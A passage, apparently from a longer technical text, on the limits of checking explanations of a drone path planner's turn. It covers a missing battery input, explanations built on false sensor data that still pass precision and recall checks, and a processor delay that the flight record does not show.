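Rerunning the planner with the same inputs doesn't reveal that the battery level is missing, because the obstacle alone is enough to reproduce the turn. Developers might discover the omission by searching the planner's code for every input it reads, but they couldn't discover it from the flight record alone.

An explanation based on wrong sensor data can also pass all the checks. One that cited the false obstacle over the field could have a precision and recall of 1.0, because removing the obstacle from the map would make the planner keep the drone flying straight. An explanation based on the false landing in Oregon could pass in the same way if the software's own log were the only evidence.

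Some causes are not inputs to the planner. Suppose an overheated processor delays the map by a second, so an obstacle appears 9 metres ahead instead of 14. The drone has to turn more sharply, and the operator asks why it reacted so late. If the software timestamps only the finished map, the record won't show the delay. The explanation "an obstacle appeared 9 metres ahead" would pass every check, but it would not lead a technician to the processor.
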